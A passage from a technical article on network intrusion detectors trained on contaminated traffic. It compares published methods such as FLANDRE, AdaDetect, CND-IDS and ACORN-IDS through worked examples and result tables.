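For tabular data, Patra and Ben Taieb used LOF or Isolation Forest, fitted to the test data, as evidence. LOF would be a poor choice for the company because next week's traffic also contains about 200 transfers. At any usual k, each transfer's nearest neighbours would be other transfers, so LOF would make them look more normal. A list of approved backup destinations would be more useful because the intruder's traffic can't influence it, as long as nobody compiled the list from the recording.

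### Excluding whole devices

Contamination is sometimes concentrated in a few places. In a network of many sites, for example, malware may have infected devices at only some of them. Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026), in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, exploit this with a method called FLANDRE. It uses federated learning, in which each site trains a model on its own data and a central server averages the results. Each site has a gateway that records the traffic of its devices, and training proceeds in rounds:

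1. The server sends the current model to every gateway.
2. Each gateway trains it briefly on its own traffic, using Deep SVDD, and returns the updated model.
3. After some initial rounds, the server sorts the returned models into two clusters and discards the one that lies further from the shared model.
4. The server averages the remaining updates, giving more weight to gateways with more data.

FLANDRE doesn't require ε or the share of infected gateways as inputs, but it assumes that most gateways are clean. On three collections of network traffic, it had F1 scores of 0.969, 0.838 and 0.823, compared with 0.916, 0.742 and 0.586 for LOE with soft labels. On the first collection, its score was within 0.004 of the score from training without contamination.

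Whether most gateways are clean depends on how many devices they have as well as on the infection rate. Kamiguchi and Nishio cite a Nokia report that about 0.1% of connected devices became infected each month. If infections were independent, a gateway with 100 devices would have a 90% chance of avoiding infection for a month. With 1,000 devices, the chance would be 37%, so most gateways of that size would be contaminated.

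Suppose the company has 20 branch offices, each with its own gateway, and the intruder is active in one of them. The 200 near-copies then count as one unusual office out of 20, however many transfers there are. This is an advantage over methods that judge each flow separately. But the server discards one of its two clusters in every round after the initial ones, even if every office is clean, so it might leave out the office that runs the quarterly backup.

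### When the loop finds the anomalies, and when it removes rare behaviour

Apart from score adjustment with outside evidence and comparison between devices, these repairs mostly rely on a detector trained on the contaminated data to identify the suspects. LOE also relies on one. For Deep SVDD and RoCA, Lₙ − Lₐ rises whenever Lₙ does, so the suspects are the points with the highest ordinary anomaly scores.

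The earlier PCA example shows how much can depend on the starting point. That detector retained 10 of 40 directions and absorbed a cluster 10 units from the average once the cluster exceeded about 0.9% of the data. Suppose the recording contains 80 or 100 identical transfers at that distance, and the 30 backup flows equally far away in another direction. The company removes the 200 flows with the largest errors and retrains.

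| | 80 transfers | 100 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| ε before removal | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Squared error of a transfer | About 100 | About 0 |
| Squared error of a backup flow | About 100 | About 100 |
| Transfers removed | 80 | 0 |
| Backup flows removed | 30 | 30 |
| Other normal flows removed | 90 | 170 |
| ε after removal | 0% | 1.02% |

One round removes the attack completely if there are 80 transfers, but if there are 100 it removes only normal flows, so the contamination rate rises. Further rounds don't help, because the transfers still have the lowest errors in the data. In this case, iterative weighting would raise the transfers' share of the total weight from 1% to about 2%, because it would give them a weight close to 1 and normal flows about 0.5 on average.

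The loop therefore works if the first detector ranks the anomalies above most normal points. Each removal then makes the next detector better at finding the rest. A good first ranking is most likely when the anomalies are scattered and ε is low, or when the first detector has had little time to learn them, as in Bopeto. If the first detector ranks the anomalies as normal, the loop reinforces its mistake.

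LOE's results on one data set of handwritten digits suggest that both outcomes can occur with the same data and settings. Over five runs with different starting weights and training splits, the soft version with NeuTraL AD had an average F1 of 0.591 and a standard deviation of 0.482. Three runs near 0.98 and two near zero would produce these figures. Qiu and colleagues prove that LOE converges, but only to a local optimum of its loss, which can have the wrong labels. In the PCA example with 100 transfers, the equivalent would be a network that keeps the transfers near the centre and pushes the backup away.

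Even a successful loop removes the backup, as the first column of the table shows. The backup forms a smaller group than the transfers and lies just as far from ordinary traffic, so the scores don't distinguish it as legitimate. A rule that deletes small, unusual groups will usually delete the backup before the attack. Stopping the loop earlier or lowering the assumed ε protects some rare behaviour but also leaves more anomalies in the training data.

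This loss barely changes the usual measures. If the repaired detector flags all 30 backup flows, its false positive rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points, and F1 gains much more from the 80 transfers it catches than it loses from these false alarms. An analyst who inspected the 200 suspects before deletion could keep the backup flows in the training data. As with Label-Trim, though, the inspection would reveal the intruder only if the transfers score high, so with 100 transfers the recording might seem clean.

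## Which class is treated as the distinct one

The repair loop can delete the quarterly backup and keep the intruder's transfers because an anomaly score contains no information about who sent a flow. Every detector therefore needs a rule for which part of its data is normal. Three rules are in use:

- **Frequency:** the class with the most points is normal.
- **Concentration:** the regions where points lie most densely are normal.
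- **Vouching:** points are normal if they resemble a sample that someone has verified.

The rules often give the same results, so people can easily overlook which one a detector uses. The results differ sharply when an attack produces a lot of traffic.

### A flood attack under the three rules

Suppose attackers flood the company's web server with nearly identical requests, and an hour's recording contains 8,000 flood flows and 2,000 ordinary ones. The flood is normal if "normal" means most frequent, because it makes up 80% of the data. It is even more clearly normal if "normal" means most concentrated. If the ordinary flows fill 500 small cells of equal size with four flows each, and the flood fills four such cells with 2,000 each, the flood is 500 times as dense. The flood would be anomalous only in comparison with traffic that someone verified before the attack.

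A detector that used either of the first two rules would score the company's customers as more suspicious than the attackers. A firewall that blocked the highest-scoring traffic would then help the attackers shut the customers out.

The table shows the results of applying the rules to the flood and to three smaller groups, each in its own recording of 10,000 flows, assuming that the IT department has verified the backup.

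| Traffic | Frequency | Concentration | Vouching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, 8,000 near-copies | Normal | Normal | Anomalous |
| Nightly transfers, 200 near-copies | Anomalous | Normal | Anomalous |
| Quarterly backup, 30 near-copies | Anomalous | Normal | Normal |
| 200 unrelated glitches | Anomalous | Anomalous | Anomalous |

MCD combines the first two rules by searching for the tightest group that contains at least half the data. In the flood recording, the tightest 7,500 flows all belong to the attack.

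Checking that the initial data are normal may also stop protecting a detector if it keeps learning. MemStream starts with a memory of verified normal points, but Bhatia and colleagues describe how storing one attack can lead it to store similar ones until the memory contains nothing else. They call such group anomalies fairly common in intrusion detection. Once the memory has filled this way, the detector accepts whatever has recently been frequent as normal.

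### The KDD Cup 1999 labels

The frequency rule has shaped KDD Cup 1999, one of the field's most widely used benchmarks. The data come from a simulated US Air Force network into which the organisers inserted attacks by hand. The full collection has about five million connection records, but most researchers use a 10% subset containing 494,021, of which only about 20% are ordinary connections.

The KDD Cup 99 data were meant for supervised learning, where having many labelled attacks is useful. The scikit-learn documentation page *sklearn.datasets.fetch_kddcup99* gives the share of attacks as 80.1% and describes it as unrealistic and inappropriate for unsupervised anomaly detection.

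Zong and colleagues, who introduced DAGMM in *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2018), dealt with this by calling the attacks normal and the ordinary connections anomalies. Many researchers have followed them, including Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues, who gave the abundance of attack records as their reason in *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies* (2024).

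Zong and colleagues also tested a reversed version, KDD-Rev, in which attacks are the anomalies, as is usual. It keeps all of the ordinary connections, about 97,300, and a random sample of a quarter as many attacks, about 24,300, for a total of 121,597 records.

Bergman and Hoshen (2020) report results for both versions in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*. Their detector, GOAD, applies many random transformations to each record and trains a network to identify which one it applied. GOAD labels a record anomalous if the network often misidentifies the transformation. The table shows F1 scores.

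| Detector | Attacks as normal (KDD) | Ordinary connections as normal (KDD-Rev) |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Autoencoder | 0.003 | 0.745 |
| LOF | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| DAGMM | 0.937 | 0.938 |
| GOAD | 0.984 | 0.989 |

Four of the five detectors scored about the same on both versions, but the autoencoder went from useless to fairly good. On KDD it did worse than flagging the right number of records at random, which would give an F1 of at least 0.2, so it must have rated most ordinary connections as more typical of attacks than many of the actual attacks. This may be a weakness of that autoencoder, since the one from the Sherbrooke experiments reached 0.938 with attacks as the normal class.

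A high score on KDD shows that a detector can learn a large class and recognise records that differ from it. This is a fair test of one-class learning in general, but it provides little evidence that the detector can find attacks. GOAD was trained on about 198,000 records known to be attacks, and a security team with that many labelled attacks would have little reason to use novelty detection.

The KDD version also can't test whether a detector finds new kinds of attack, which is the main reason to use novelty detection on a network. An attack unlike those in training would get a high anomaly score, but so do ordinary connections such as email and web browsing, because they are the "anomalies" in this version. The detector would therefore group the new attack with ordinary traffic.

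When Bergman and Hoshen added anomalies to the KDD training data, GOAD made fewer errors than DAGMM at every contamination rate they tried. But the anomalies they added were ordinary traffic, as in the Sherbrooke experiments on this dataset.

KDD-Rev is much closer to real use, because the detectors learn ordinary traffic and then look for attacks. GOAD's F1 of 0.989 means it missed about 270 of the 24,300 attacks and raised about as many false alarms. The two numbers match because Bergman and Hoshen set the threshold to flag exactly as many records as the test set had anomalies. The company could not set its threshold this way.

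An overall F1 can also hide the failure to detect one kind of attack, as in the bot experiment. A flood produces far more connections than a break-in. If floods made up 95% of the attack records, a detector with this kind of threshold could catch every flood, miss every break-in and still have an F1 of about 0.95.

Small differences between detectors on KDD-Rev also mean little. Kato, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Rate-Distortion Optimization Guided Autoencoder for Isometric Embedding in Euclidean Latent Space*, ran DAGMM on the same data and got 0.978 instead of 0.938. The two published DAGMM results therefore differ by 0.040, while their own detector, at 0.987, beat DAGMM by only 0.009 in their experiment.

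### What "concentrated" means

Readers can check whether a study labels attacks as normal, but the concentration rule is harder to spot because it is built into many detectors. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, state it as the assumption that "anomalies are not concentrated". They define h(x) as the density of the data relative to a reference distribution μ, and treat a point x as anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ, where the user chooses the level ρ.

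The result depends on μ as well as on ρ. Suppose 1,000 flows are between 1 and 10 kilobytes in size, and another 1,000 are between 1,000 and 10,000 kilobytes. The small flows are on average 1,000 times as dense as the large ones if the reference is uniform on the ordinary scale, but the two groups are on average equally dense if it is uniform on a logarithmic scale. Taking the logarithm of flow sizes during data preparation can therefore change which flows count as anomalies. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods, including nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly use a uniform reference.

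The assumption can also be applied to different distributions. Patra and Ben Taieb apply it to each class separately, assuming that normal data are concentrated and anomalies are not. Steinwart and colleagues' definition uses the density of the distribution that produced the training data. When the training data are contaminated, that distribution is a mixture of normal data and anomalies, so a dense group of attacks can pass as normal.

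### Classification against a uniform reference

This definition leads to a practical method, because it turns anomaly detection into a problem with two classes. The second class consists of artificial points that stand for "everything else":

1. Label every training point "real".
2. Draw artificial points from μ and label them "artificial".
3. Train an ordinary classifier on both. The real points get a total weight of 1/(1 + ρ) and the artificial ones ρ/(1 + ρ).
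4. Flag a new point if the classifier considers it more likely to be artificial.

With these weights, the probability that a point at x is real is

P(real | x) = h(x) / (h(x) + ρ)

This is above one half exactly when h(x) is above ρ, so a perfect classifier would flag the points that the definition calls anomalies. Researchers had long trained detectors on artificial points as a rule of thumb. Steinwart and colleagues proved that this method works if the points come from μ and the weights match ρ. Their version uses an SVM and converges to the correct region as the training set grows.

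On the company's recording, it would converge to a region that includes the attack. In the earlier example, the 9,800 ordinary flows fill 500 of 10,000 equal cells, and the 200 transfers fill four others. A uniform reference puts 0.01% of its points in each cell. The table gives the results for ρ = 1, including a row for the case where the 200 anomalies are instead scattered evenly over all the cells.

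| Cell | Share of the recording | h | P(real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.196% | 19.6 | 0.95 |
| Nightly transfers | 0.5% | 50 | 0.98 |
| Scattered anomalies only | 0.0002% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The classifier detects all the scattered anomalies except the few that fall among ordinary traffic, but it scores the transfers as more normal than ordinary traffic. Changing ρ doesn't help, because any value below 19.6 accepts both groups, and a value between 19.6 and 50 rejects all the ordinary traffic while accepting the transfers.

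The method has another attraction, which contamination also spoils. Steinwart and colleagues show how to compare detectors without any labelled anomalies, by computing

risk = (alarm rate + ρ · volume) / (1 + ρ)

where the alarm rate is the share of real points that a detector flags and the volume is the share of artificial points that it accepts. A lower risk is better. At ρ = 1, a detector that accepts only the 500 ordinary cells has an alarm rate of 2% and a volume of 5%, so its risk is 0.035. A detector that also accepts the four attack cells has an alarm rate of zero and a volume of 5.04%, so its risk is 0.0252. If the company used this measure to choose between them, it would pick the detector that misses the intruder.

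Steinwart and colleagues tested the method on the outgoing traffic of one computer over 16 months. Their SVM and a mixture of Gaussians had much lower risk than a one-class SVM and a single Gaussian at nearly every ρ. Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class SVM because it doesn't use a reference distribution. The data had no labelled attacks, so the experiment measured how tightly each detector enclosed the traffic rather than how many attacks it could find.

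Their data also show that frequency and concentration depend on what one counts. Each data point summarised an hour of traffic with 12 features, such as the number of sessions and of distinct destinations. If the computer had taken part in a flood for one hour, the flood would have been a single unusual point among 11,664. In a recording of individual flows, the same flood could make up most of the data points. Hourly summaries would help less against an attack that recurs every night, because 16 months would contain nearly 500 similar hours.

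### Choosing a better reference

A uniform distribution is only one choice of μ, and a different one can make the method work on contaminated data. In the mixture model, x is more likely to be normal than anomalous if (1 − ε)p⁺(x) > εp⁻(x). Adding εp⁻(x) to both sides gives

p(x) > 2ε · p⁻(x)

The left-hand side is now the density of the contaminated data, which the company can estimate. Steinwart and colleagues therefore note that their method gives the best possible classifier if μ is the true distribution of anomalies and ρ = 2ε, even though none of the training points are labelled.

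In the company's example, each attack cell contains a quarter of all anomalies, so 2ε · p⁻ is 0.04 × 0.25 = 1%. Each cell contains only 0.5% of the recording, so the classifier correctly flags it. But to use this reference, the company would have to know what the intruder's traffic looks like and how much of it there is.

A uniform reference also works less well when the data have many features. If ordinary flows stay within the middle half of the range of each of 40 features, a uniformly drawn point has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of falling inside that region. Nearly all the artificial points are then so different from real traffic that a classifier can separate them with a very loose boundary, and attacks can fall inside that boundary too.

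### Altered traffic as the other class

Artificial points can be harder to distinguish from real traffic if they start as real flows. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs*, do this with a method called CLAN. It uses contrastive training, which teaches a network to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Such methods usually treat an altered copy of a flow as similar to the original and other flows as dissimilar. CLAN swaps these roles:

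1. Take a batch of flows that are assumed to be normal.
2. Make an altered copy of each by replacing some of its features with random values.
3. Train the network to place the original flows close together and the altered copies at least a set distance away.
4. After training, average the network's outputs for all the training flows, and use the distance from this centre as the anomaly score.

The score resembles that of Deep SVDD, but training also pushes the altered copies away from the centre. Wilkie and colleagues state that the approach works only if most of the training data belong to a single class. It therefore relies on the frequency rule unless someone has cleaned the data first.

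CLAN was trained on data from which every malicious flow had been removed. On a corrected version of a well-known intrusion data set, its mean AUROC over 13 types of attack was 0.959, compared with 0.927 for the best of eight anomaly detectors and 0.907 for the best of seven other self-supervised methods. On distributed floods, CLAN reached 0.997, so a flood is easy to detect when the training data contain none.

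CLAN's advantage varied between attacks. It scored 0.992 on one slow denial-of-service attack, where no other self-supervised method exceeded 0.634, but all seven of the others did better than it on botnet traffic. Wilkie and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method and appear to have removed attacks only from the training part of each validation split. If so, they used labelled attacks to choose the settings, and a company without labelled attacks might get worse results.

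The training data were clean, so these results don't show how contamination affects CLAN, but its training procedure suggests what would happen. The transfers would enter the first step as normal flows, and the network would learn to place them near the centre. At ε = 2%, about 4% of the pairs it pulls together would contain a transfer and an ordinary flow. In the flood recording, 64% of the pairs would contain two flood flows, and the centre would lie mostly among the attackers' traffic.

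The altered copies would do little to prevent this. A copy of an ordinary flow would push the transfers away only if it happened to acquire the destination, size and duration of a transfer. Copies of the transfers would be similar to the attack but not identical, so the network might learn to reject variations on the attack while accepting the original. The detector could then still catch the intruder if they changed their method, but not while they continued the nightly transfers.

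Astrid and colleagues train a second network to alter normal records, instead of altering them at random. This network adds as much noise as it can to a record while keeping the result easy for an autoencoder to reproduce. The autoencoder learns to turn the altered record back into the original. This directly targets over-generalisation, because the second network searches for unusual inputs that the autoencoder reproduces too well.

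In a contaminated recording, that search could in principle lead from an ordinary flow to the region of the transfers. The autoencoder would then be trained both to turn such inputs into ordinary flows and to reproduce the real transfers, and the outcome would depend on which examples were more numerous. Astrid and colleagues assume that the training data are all normal, and on KDD they use attacks as the normal class, so their network-intrusion test doesn't show what would happen in this case.

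All these methods treat the entire training set as normal, and the user can't tell from artificial points which training points are attacks. However, Steinwart and colleagues' framework also allows an unknown reference distribution, as long as the user can sample from it. The second class could therefore consist of real, unlabelled traffic, with only verified flows in the normal class.

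## Learning from trusted normal examples and an unlabelled mixture

Suppose the company's security team verifies a sample of ordinary flows, for example by tracing each one to a known program and user. The team now has this trusted normal set and the recording of 10,000 flows, 200 of which are the intruder's transfers. It can train a classifier to tell the two data sets apart, and the classifier learns about the attack from the same 200 transfers that mislead other detectors. Blanchard and colleagues proved that, with enough data, such a classifier detects the transfers as well as one trained on labelled attacks.

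### Why the comparison works

For any given false positive rate, the best detector flags the points where the ratio p⁻(x)/p⁺(x) is highest. Statisticians call this result the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The company can't estimate that ratio because it has no sample of anomalies, but it can estimate p(x)/p⁺(x) because it has samples of both the mixture and the normal class. Dividing the mixture formula by p⁺(x) gives

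p(x)/p⁺(x) = (1 − ε) + ε · p⁻(x)/p⁺(x)

Since ε is the same for every x, the two ratios rank all points in the same order whenever ε is above zero. The false positive rate depends only on normal points, which are the same in both problems. The best test of normal against mixture is therefore also the best test of normal against anomaly. The team doesn't need to know ε or assume that anomalies are rare or scattered.

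In the earlier example, ordinary traffic fills 500 cells evenly and the transfers fall in four other cells. The table adds a harder case, in which the intruder disguises the transfers so they fall in four of those 500 cells.

| Cell | Share of normal traffic | Share of the recording | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic only | 0.2% | 0.196% | 0.98 |
| Transfers only | 0% | 0.5% | Infinite |
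| Ordinary traffic and disguised transfers | 0.2% | 0.696% | 3.48 |

Near-copies make the attack easier to find here because they raise the ratio in their cell, whereas they were a problem for nearest-neighbour detectors. Even the disguised transfers can be detected, since flagging their four cells catches all 200 and falsely flags only 0.8% of ordinary traffic. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, a single anomaly in a dense normal region looks normal, but many anomalies there make the mixture denser than normal data alone would be.

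### What normal-only detectors assume

A detector trained only on trusted data can estimate p⁺ but not p⁻, so it flags points where p⁺ is low. This gives the same ranking as p⁻/p⁺ only if p⁻ is constant wherever normal data occur. Using such a detector therefore means assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over the normal region, even if nobody chose a uniform reference distribution. The detector can't find the disguised transfers, because p⁺ is the same in their cells as in the other 496.

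The assumption that anomalies lie where normal points are sparse can fail badly on real data. Blanchard and colleagues tested a normal-only detector on 18 data sets, and its AUROC on the "ionosphere" set was 0.256. The anomalies there tended to lie in denser parts of the normal region than the normal points did. A detector that also used an unlabelled sample, half of it anomalies, reached 0.926.

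### The price of a low contamination rate

These arguments assume that the classifier estimates the ratio perfectly. A real one makes mistakes, and they cost more when anomalies are rare.

If ε is 1%, then 100 of the 10,000 flows in the recording are anomalies. A detector might have the same false positive rate as the best possible one but accept an extra 0.2% of the recording, which is 20 flows. Both detectors accept the same share of ordinary traffic, so all 20 must be anomalies, and the worse detector misses an extra fifth of the attacks. An error of 0.002 on the mixture is therefore an error of 0.2 on the anomalies.

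Blanchard and colleagues prove the general bound

excess miss rate ≤ (excess on the mixture + (1 − ε) · s) / ε

where the excess on the mixture is the additional share of the mixture that the detector accepts, and s is the amount by which its false positive rate exceeds the permitted limit. At ε = 1%, an s of just 0.001 can add another 0.099 to the miss rate.

In their analysis, the excess shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. If ε falls to a tenth of its value, keeping the same guarantee takes about 100 times as much data, both trusted and unlabelled. This is a worst case, and detecting an attack far from all ordinary traffic takes much less data.

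A small trusted set can also leave some ordinary cells empty by chance. If the team verifies 1,000 flows, each of the 500 ordinary cells contains two on average, but about 68 contain none. A method that only counted flows per cell would mistake those for attack cells. Smoothing over neighbouring cells prevents most of these mistakes, but too much smoothing would blur a narrow attack into the traffic around it.

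### When the recording may be clean

If ε is zero, the recording contains no anomalies and comes from the same distribution as the trusted set. The ratio is then 1 everywhere, so a classifier can learn only noise, and the company would have a useless detector.

Blanchard and colleagues propose a hybrid that adds artificial, uniformly spread points to the unlabelled data. If there are no anomalies, the artificial points are the only difference between the two samples, and the classifier becomes a normal-only detector. If there are many anomalies, they have more influence than the artificial points. The table gives the AUROC of each of three detectors, averaged over the 18 data sets. The hybrid in the last column adds half as many artificial points as there are unlabelled ones.

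| ε in the unlabelled data | Trusted data only | Trusted and unlabelled data | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.716 | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| 20% | 0.716 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| 10% | 0.716 | 0.698 | 0.741 |
| 0% | 0.716 | 0.510 | 0.698 |

Without the artificial points, using the unlabelled data already made detection slightly worse at an anomaly rate of 10%. But the smallest data sets had fewer than ten anomalies at that rate, so detection could be better on a recording with thousands of flows at the same ε. The hybrid is the safer choice for a company that doesn't know whether anyone has broken in, because it scored 0.025 higher than the normal-only detector at 10% and 0.018 lower at zero.

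The same ratio can also be used to estimate ε. Where there are no anomalies, it equals 1 − ε, so the ordinary cells in the earlier table, with a ratio of 0.98, imply a contamination rate of 2%. This works only if some part of the normal region is free of anomalies. If half of the intruder's flows followed the same distribution as ordinary traffic, the lowest ratio would be 0.99 and the estimate would be 1%. More data would not correct this error, because counting some normal points as anomalies fits the data equally well. Blanchard and colleagues therefore define ε as the smallest share of anomalies that explains the difference between the two samples.

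Any detector, good or bad, gives a lower bound:

ε ≥ 1 − (share of the mixture accepted) / (share of normal data accepted)

The detector that flags the four cells with disguised transfers accepts 99.2% of normal traffic and 97.2% of the recording, so ε is at least about 2%. With finite samples, the team has to allow a margin of error. If the bound is still above zero after that, the recording contains something the trusted set doesn't, which would be reason enough to investigate.

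Blanchard and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can give a useful corresponding upper bound for continuous data, because anomalies can resemble normal points arbitrarily closely. The team can therefore show that its recording contains anomalies, but it cannot rule them out.

### AdaDetect and false discoveries

An analyst who has to investigate every alarm may care less about the false positive rate than about the share of alarms that turn out to be false. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, limit the expected value of that share, the false discovery rate. Their method, AdaDetect, works as follows:

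1. Split the trusted set into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Pool the held-out part with the unlabelled points, and train a classifier to tell the training part from the pool.
3. Score each point in the pool by the classifier's estimate of the probability that it belongs there.
4. Compare each unlabelled point's score with those of the held-out trusted points to get a p-value, as in conformal outlier detection.
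5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

Adding trusted points to the pool lowers its contamination rate, but this doesn't change the order in which an ideal classifier ranks points, as long as the rate stays above zero. It also means that the classifier treats held-out trusted points and normal unlabelled points in the same way, so their scores are comparable even though both were used in training. The conformal method in the earlier section kept its reference sample out of training, so it could not learn from the attacks in the unlabelled data without treating the two samples differently.

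The limit on false discoveries holds for any classifier, but a poor classifier finds fewer anomalies. By the same calculation as for conformal outlier detection, catching all 200 transfers among the company's 10,000 flows with at most 10% false discoveries requires at least 499 held-out trusted flows. When trusted data are plentiful, Marandon and colleagues recommend holding out as many trusted points as there are unlabelled ones, and using four times that number for training. For the company, that would be 50,000 trusted flows in total.

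The experiments compared AdaDetect with a conformal detector that trains only on normal data. Each test used 5,000 trusted points and 1,000 unlabelled points, 100 of them anomalies, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. The table gives the average share of anomalies found.

| Data | Isolation Forest, normal data only | AdaDetect with a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% |
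| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% |
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 3% |

All the methods kept the average false discovery rate within the limit, but the choice of classifier still mattered a lot. When the task was to find 9s among 4s in the digit data, AdaDetect found 93% of the anomalies with a neural network designed for images. A one-class detector built on a similar network found 3%, so most of the gain came from the unlabelled data rather than the network.

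Marandon and colleagues note that simpler one-class methods can do better when anomalies are very sparse, which is consistent with the 1/ε bound. The random split is another weakness, because a user could try many splits and report the most convenient result. On a network, the assumption most likely to fail is that normal points in the trusted set and the unlabelled data follow the same distribution.

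### Labelled anomalies instead of trusted normal points

Sometimes the labelled examples are anomalies instead of normal data. For example, investigators may have identified some attacks but be unable to confirm that any of the remaining traffic is normal. Learning from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture is called positive-unlabelled learning, and here the anomalies are the "positive" class.

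Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data*, start from the same mixture formula. Let E_U, E_A and E_N be averages over the unlabelled data, the anomalies and the normal class. For any loss L,

(1 − ε) · E_N[L] = E_U[L] − ε · E_A[L]

The company can therefore calculate the average over normal points, which nobody has labelled, from the averages over the recording and the labelled transfers. Suppose ε is 2%, and the average squared distance from the centre of a Deep SVDD model is 3 for the recording and 100 for the labelled transfers. The normal flows then contribute 3 − 0.02 × 100 = 1 to the loss, and the attack contributes the other 2, or two thirds of the total.

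The full training objective is

ε · E_A[L₁] + |E_U[L₀] − ε · E_A[L₀]|

where L₀ is the loss for treating a point as normal and L₁ the loss for treating it as an anomaly. For Deep SVDD, these are d² and 1/d², the same pair as in LOE. The absolute value is there because a flexible network can otherwise push the difference far below zero, although the normal points' true loss can't be negative.

The experiments used eight image datasets. On the first four, the training data held 4,500 unlabelled normal images, 250 unlabelled anomalies and 250 labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, the corrected Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.709 for the ordinary version. Deep SAD, which uses the labelled anomalies but treats all unlabelled data as normal, scored 0.726. Takahashi and colleagues set ε to 10%, although only 5.3% of the unlabelled images were anomalies, so the method doesn't seem to need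 an exact value of ε.

The method needs the unlabelled anomalies to resemble the labelled ones. If the company labelled some of the nightly transfers but a second intruder was in the recording, the formula would subtract only the first intruder's share, and training would treat the second intruder's traffic as normal. The experiments didn't cover this case, but they did test kinds of anomaly that were absent from training. On CIFAR-10 the method detected those as well as the familiar kinds. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC dropped from 0.700 for familiar anomalies to 0.573 for new ones, below the 0.665 of a plain autoencoder.

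In *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators*, Le, Patra and Ben Taieb (2023) combine trusted normal points, labelled anomalies and unlabelled data. They labelled 5% of the training points and compared their linear detector with a method that had only the normal labels and the unlabelled data. On a data set with 2% anomalies, adding about five labelled anomalies raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.98. On a data set with 40% anomalies, AUROC rose only from about 0.93 to 0.94. This fits the 1/ε bound, because unlabelled data contain little information about rare anomalies, so a few labels can add a lot. However, both methods assumed a contamination rate of 20% on every data set, which may have lowered the comparison method's AUROC where the true rate was 2%.

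### CND-IDS and ACORN-IDS

The methods so far use a fixed sample of unlabelled data. CND-IDS, the intrusion detector that Fuhrman and colleagues built, applies a similar idea to a stream. They consider its main strength to be the assumption that normal data form a distinct class and that everything else is anomalous. For each new batch of traffic, it works in five steps:

1. Divide the batch into K clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres.
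2. Assign each trusted point to its nearest cluster. Label a cluster normal if it contains at least one trusted point, and anomalous otherwise.
3. Train an autoencoder so that points with the same label get similar codes and points with different labels get distant ones.
4. Encode the trusted points and fit PCA to their codes.
5. Encode each new flow and use PCA's reconstruction error on its code as the anomaly score.

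The training in step 3 uses a "triplet" loss. It takes a point a, a point b with the same label and a point c with the other label, and computes

max(d(a, b) − d(a, c) + m, 0)

where d is the distance between codes. The loss is zero once c is further from a than b is, by at least the margin m. A second term keeps enough information in the codes for the autoencoder to reconstruct the original flows.

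The unlabelled stream affects the codes but isn't used to fit the PCA, so an attack can't directly pull the retained subspace towards itself, as it did in the earlier PCA example. A wrong label in step 2 can still do harm, because the autoencoder would then learn to place the attack close to ordinary traffic.

*ACORN-IDS* keeps these steps and adds two memories of up to 10,000 points each, one for trusted flows and one for stream flows with their cluster labels. It trains on a mix of stored and new points so that the detector doesn't forget earlier traffic. It also receives a new trusted set each period. It sets the threshold two standard deviations above the mean score of held-out trusted flows, which would give a false positive rate of about 2.3% if the scores were Gaussian. CND-IDS chose the threshold with the best F1, which requires labelled attacks.

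### What the unlabelled stream added

On four network traffic datasets, CND-IDS had an average F1 1.08 times that of plain PCA fitted to trusted data. Removing the loss that uses the cluster labels lowered CND-IDS's average F1 from 0.77 to 0.66.

The successor's tests covered five collections, each divided into four or five periods with different types of attack. In one experiment, only the attacks changed. In the other, normal traffic changed too, because each period was assigned a different cluster of it. On average, ACORN-IDS had a 62% higher F1 than ADCN, a clustering network that learns from unlabelled streams, and did 58% better on attacks from periods it had not yet reached.

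ADCN is a weak baseline, even though it uses a few labelled attacks. The 58% difference is between average F1 scores of 0.526 and ADCN's 0.332 when only the attacks changed, but ADCN scored zero on one of the five collections. On the other four, the averages were 0.523 and 0.415, a difference of 26%.

Comparison with detectors trained only on trusted data is a harder test. In the experiment with changing normal traffic, *ACORN-IDS* gave these detectors the same trusted sets and memory of earlier sets as its own method, so the comparison comes closer to measuring the value of the unlabelled stream. On attacks that had already appeared in the stream, ACORN-IDS had an F1 about 18% higher than the best of these detectors. The table shows F1 on attacks from future periods. SLAD is a deep novelty detector.

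| Data | ACORN-IDS | SLAD | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-IIoTID | 0.630 | 0.697 | 0.750 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.673 | 0.498 | 0.547 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.286 | 0.525 | 0.503 |
| CICIDS2018 | 0.456 | 0.394 | 0.171 |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.807 |
| Average | 0.572 | 0.587 | 0.556 |

The stream helped detect attacks that it contained but, on average, not attacks that appeared only later. This fits the theory, in which comparing trusted data with a mixture gives the best test against the anomalies in that mixture but no guarantee against anomalies from another source. The company's intruder is already in the recording, so the result for attacks contained in the stream is the relevant one.

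Attacks make up between 7% (WUSTL-IIoT) and 49% (X-IIoTID) of these collections, far more than in a typical office network. Under the 1/ε bound, a stream with 1% or 2% attacks should contribute much less, but neither paper tested one.

### How far the trusted set can be trusted

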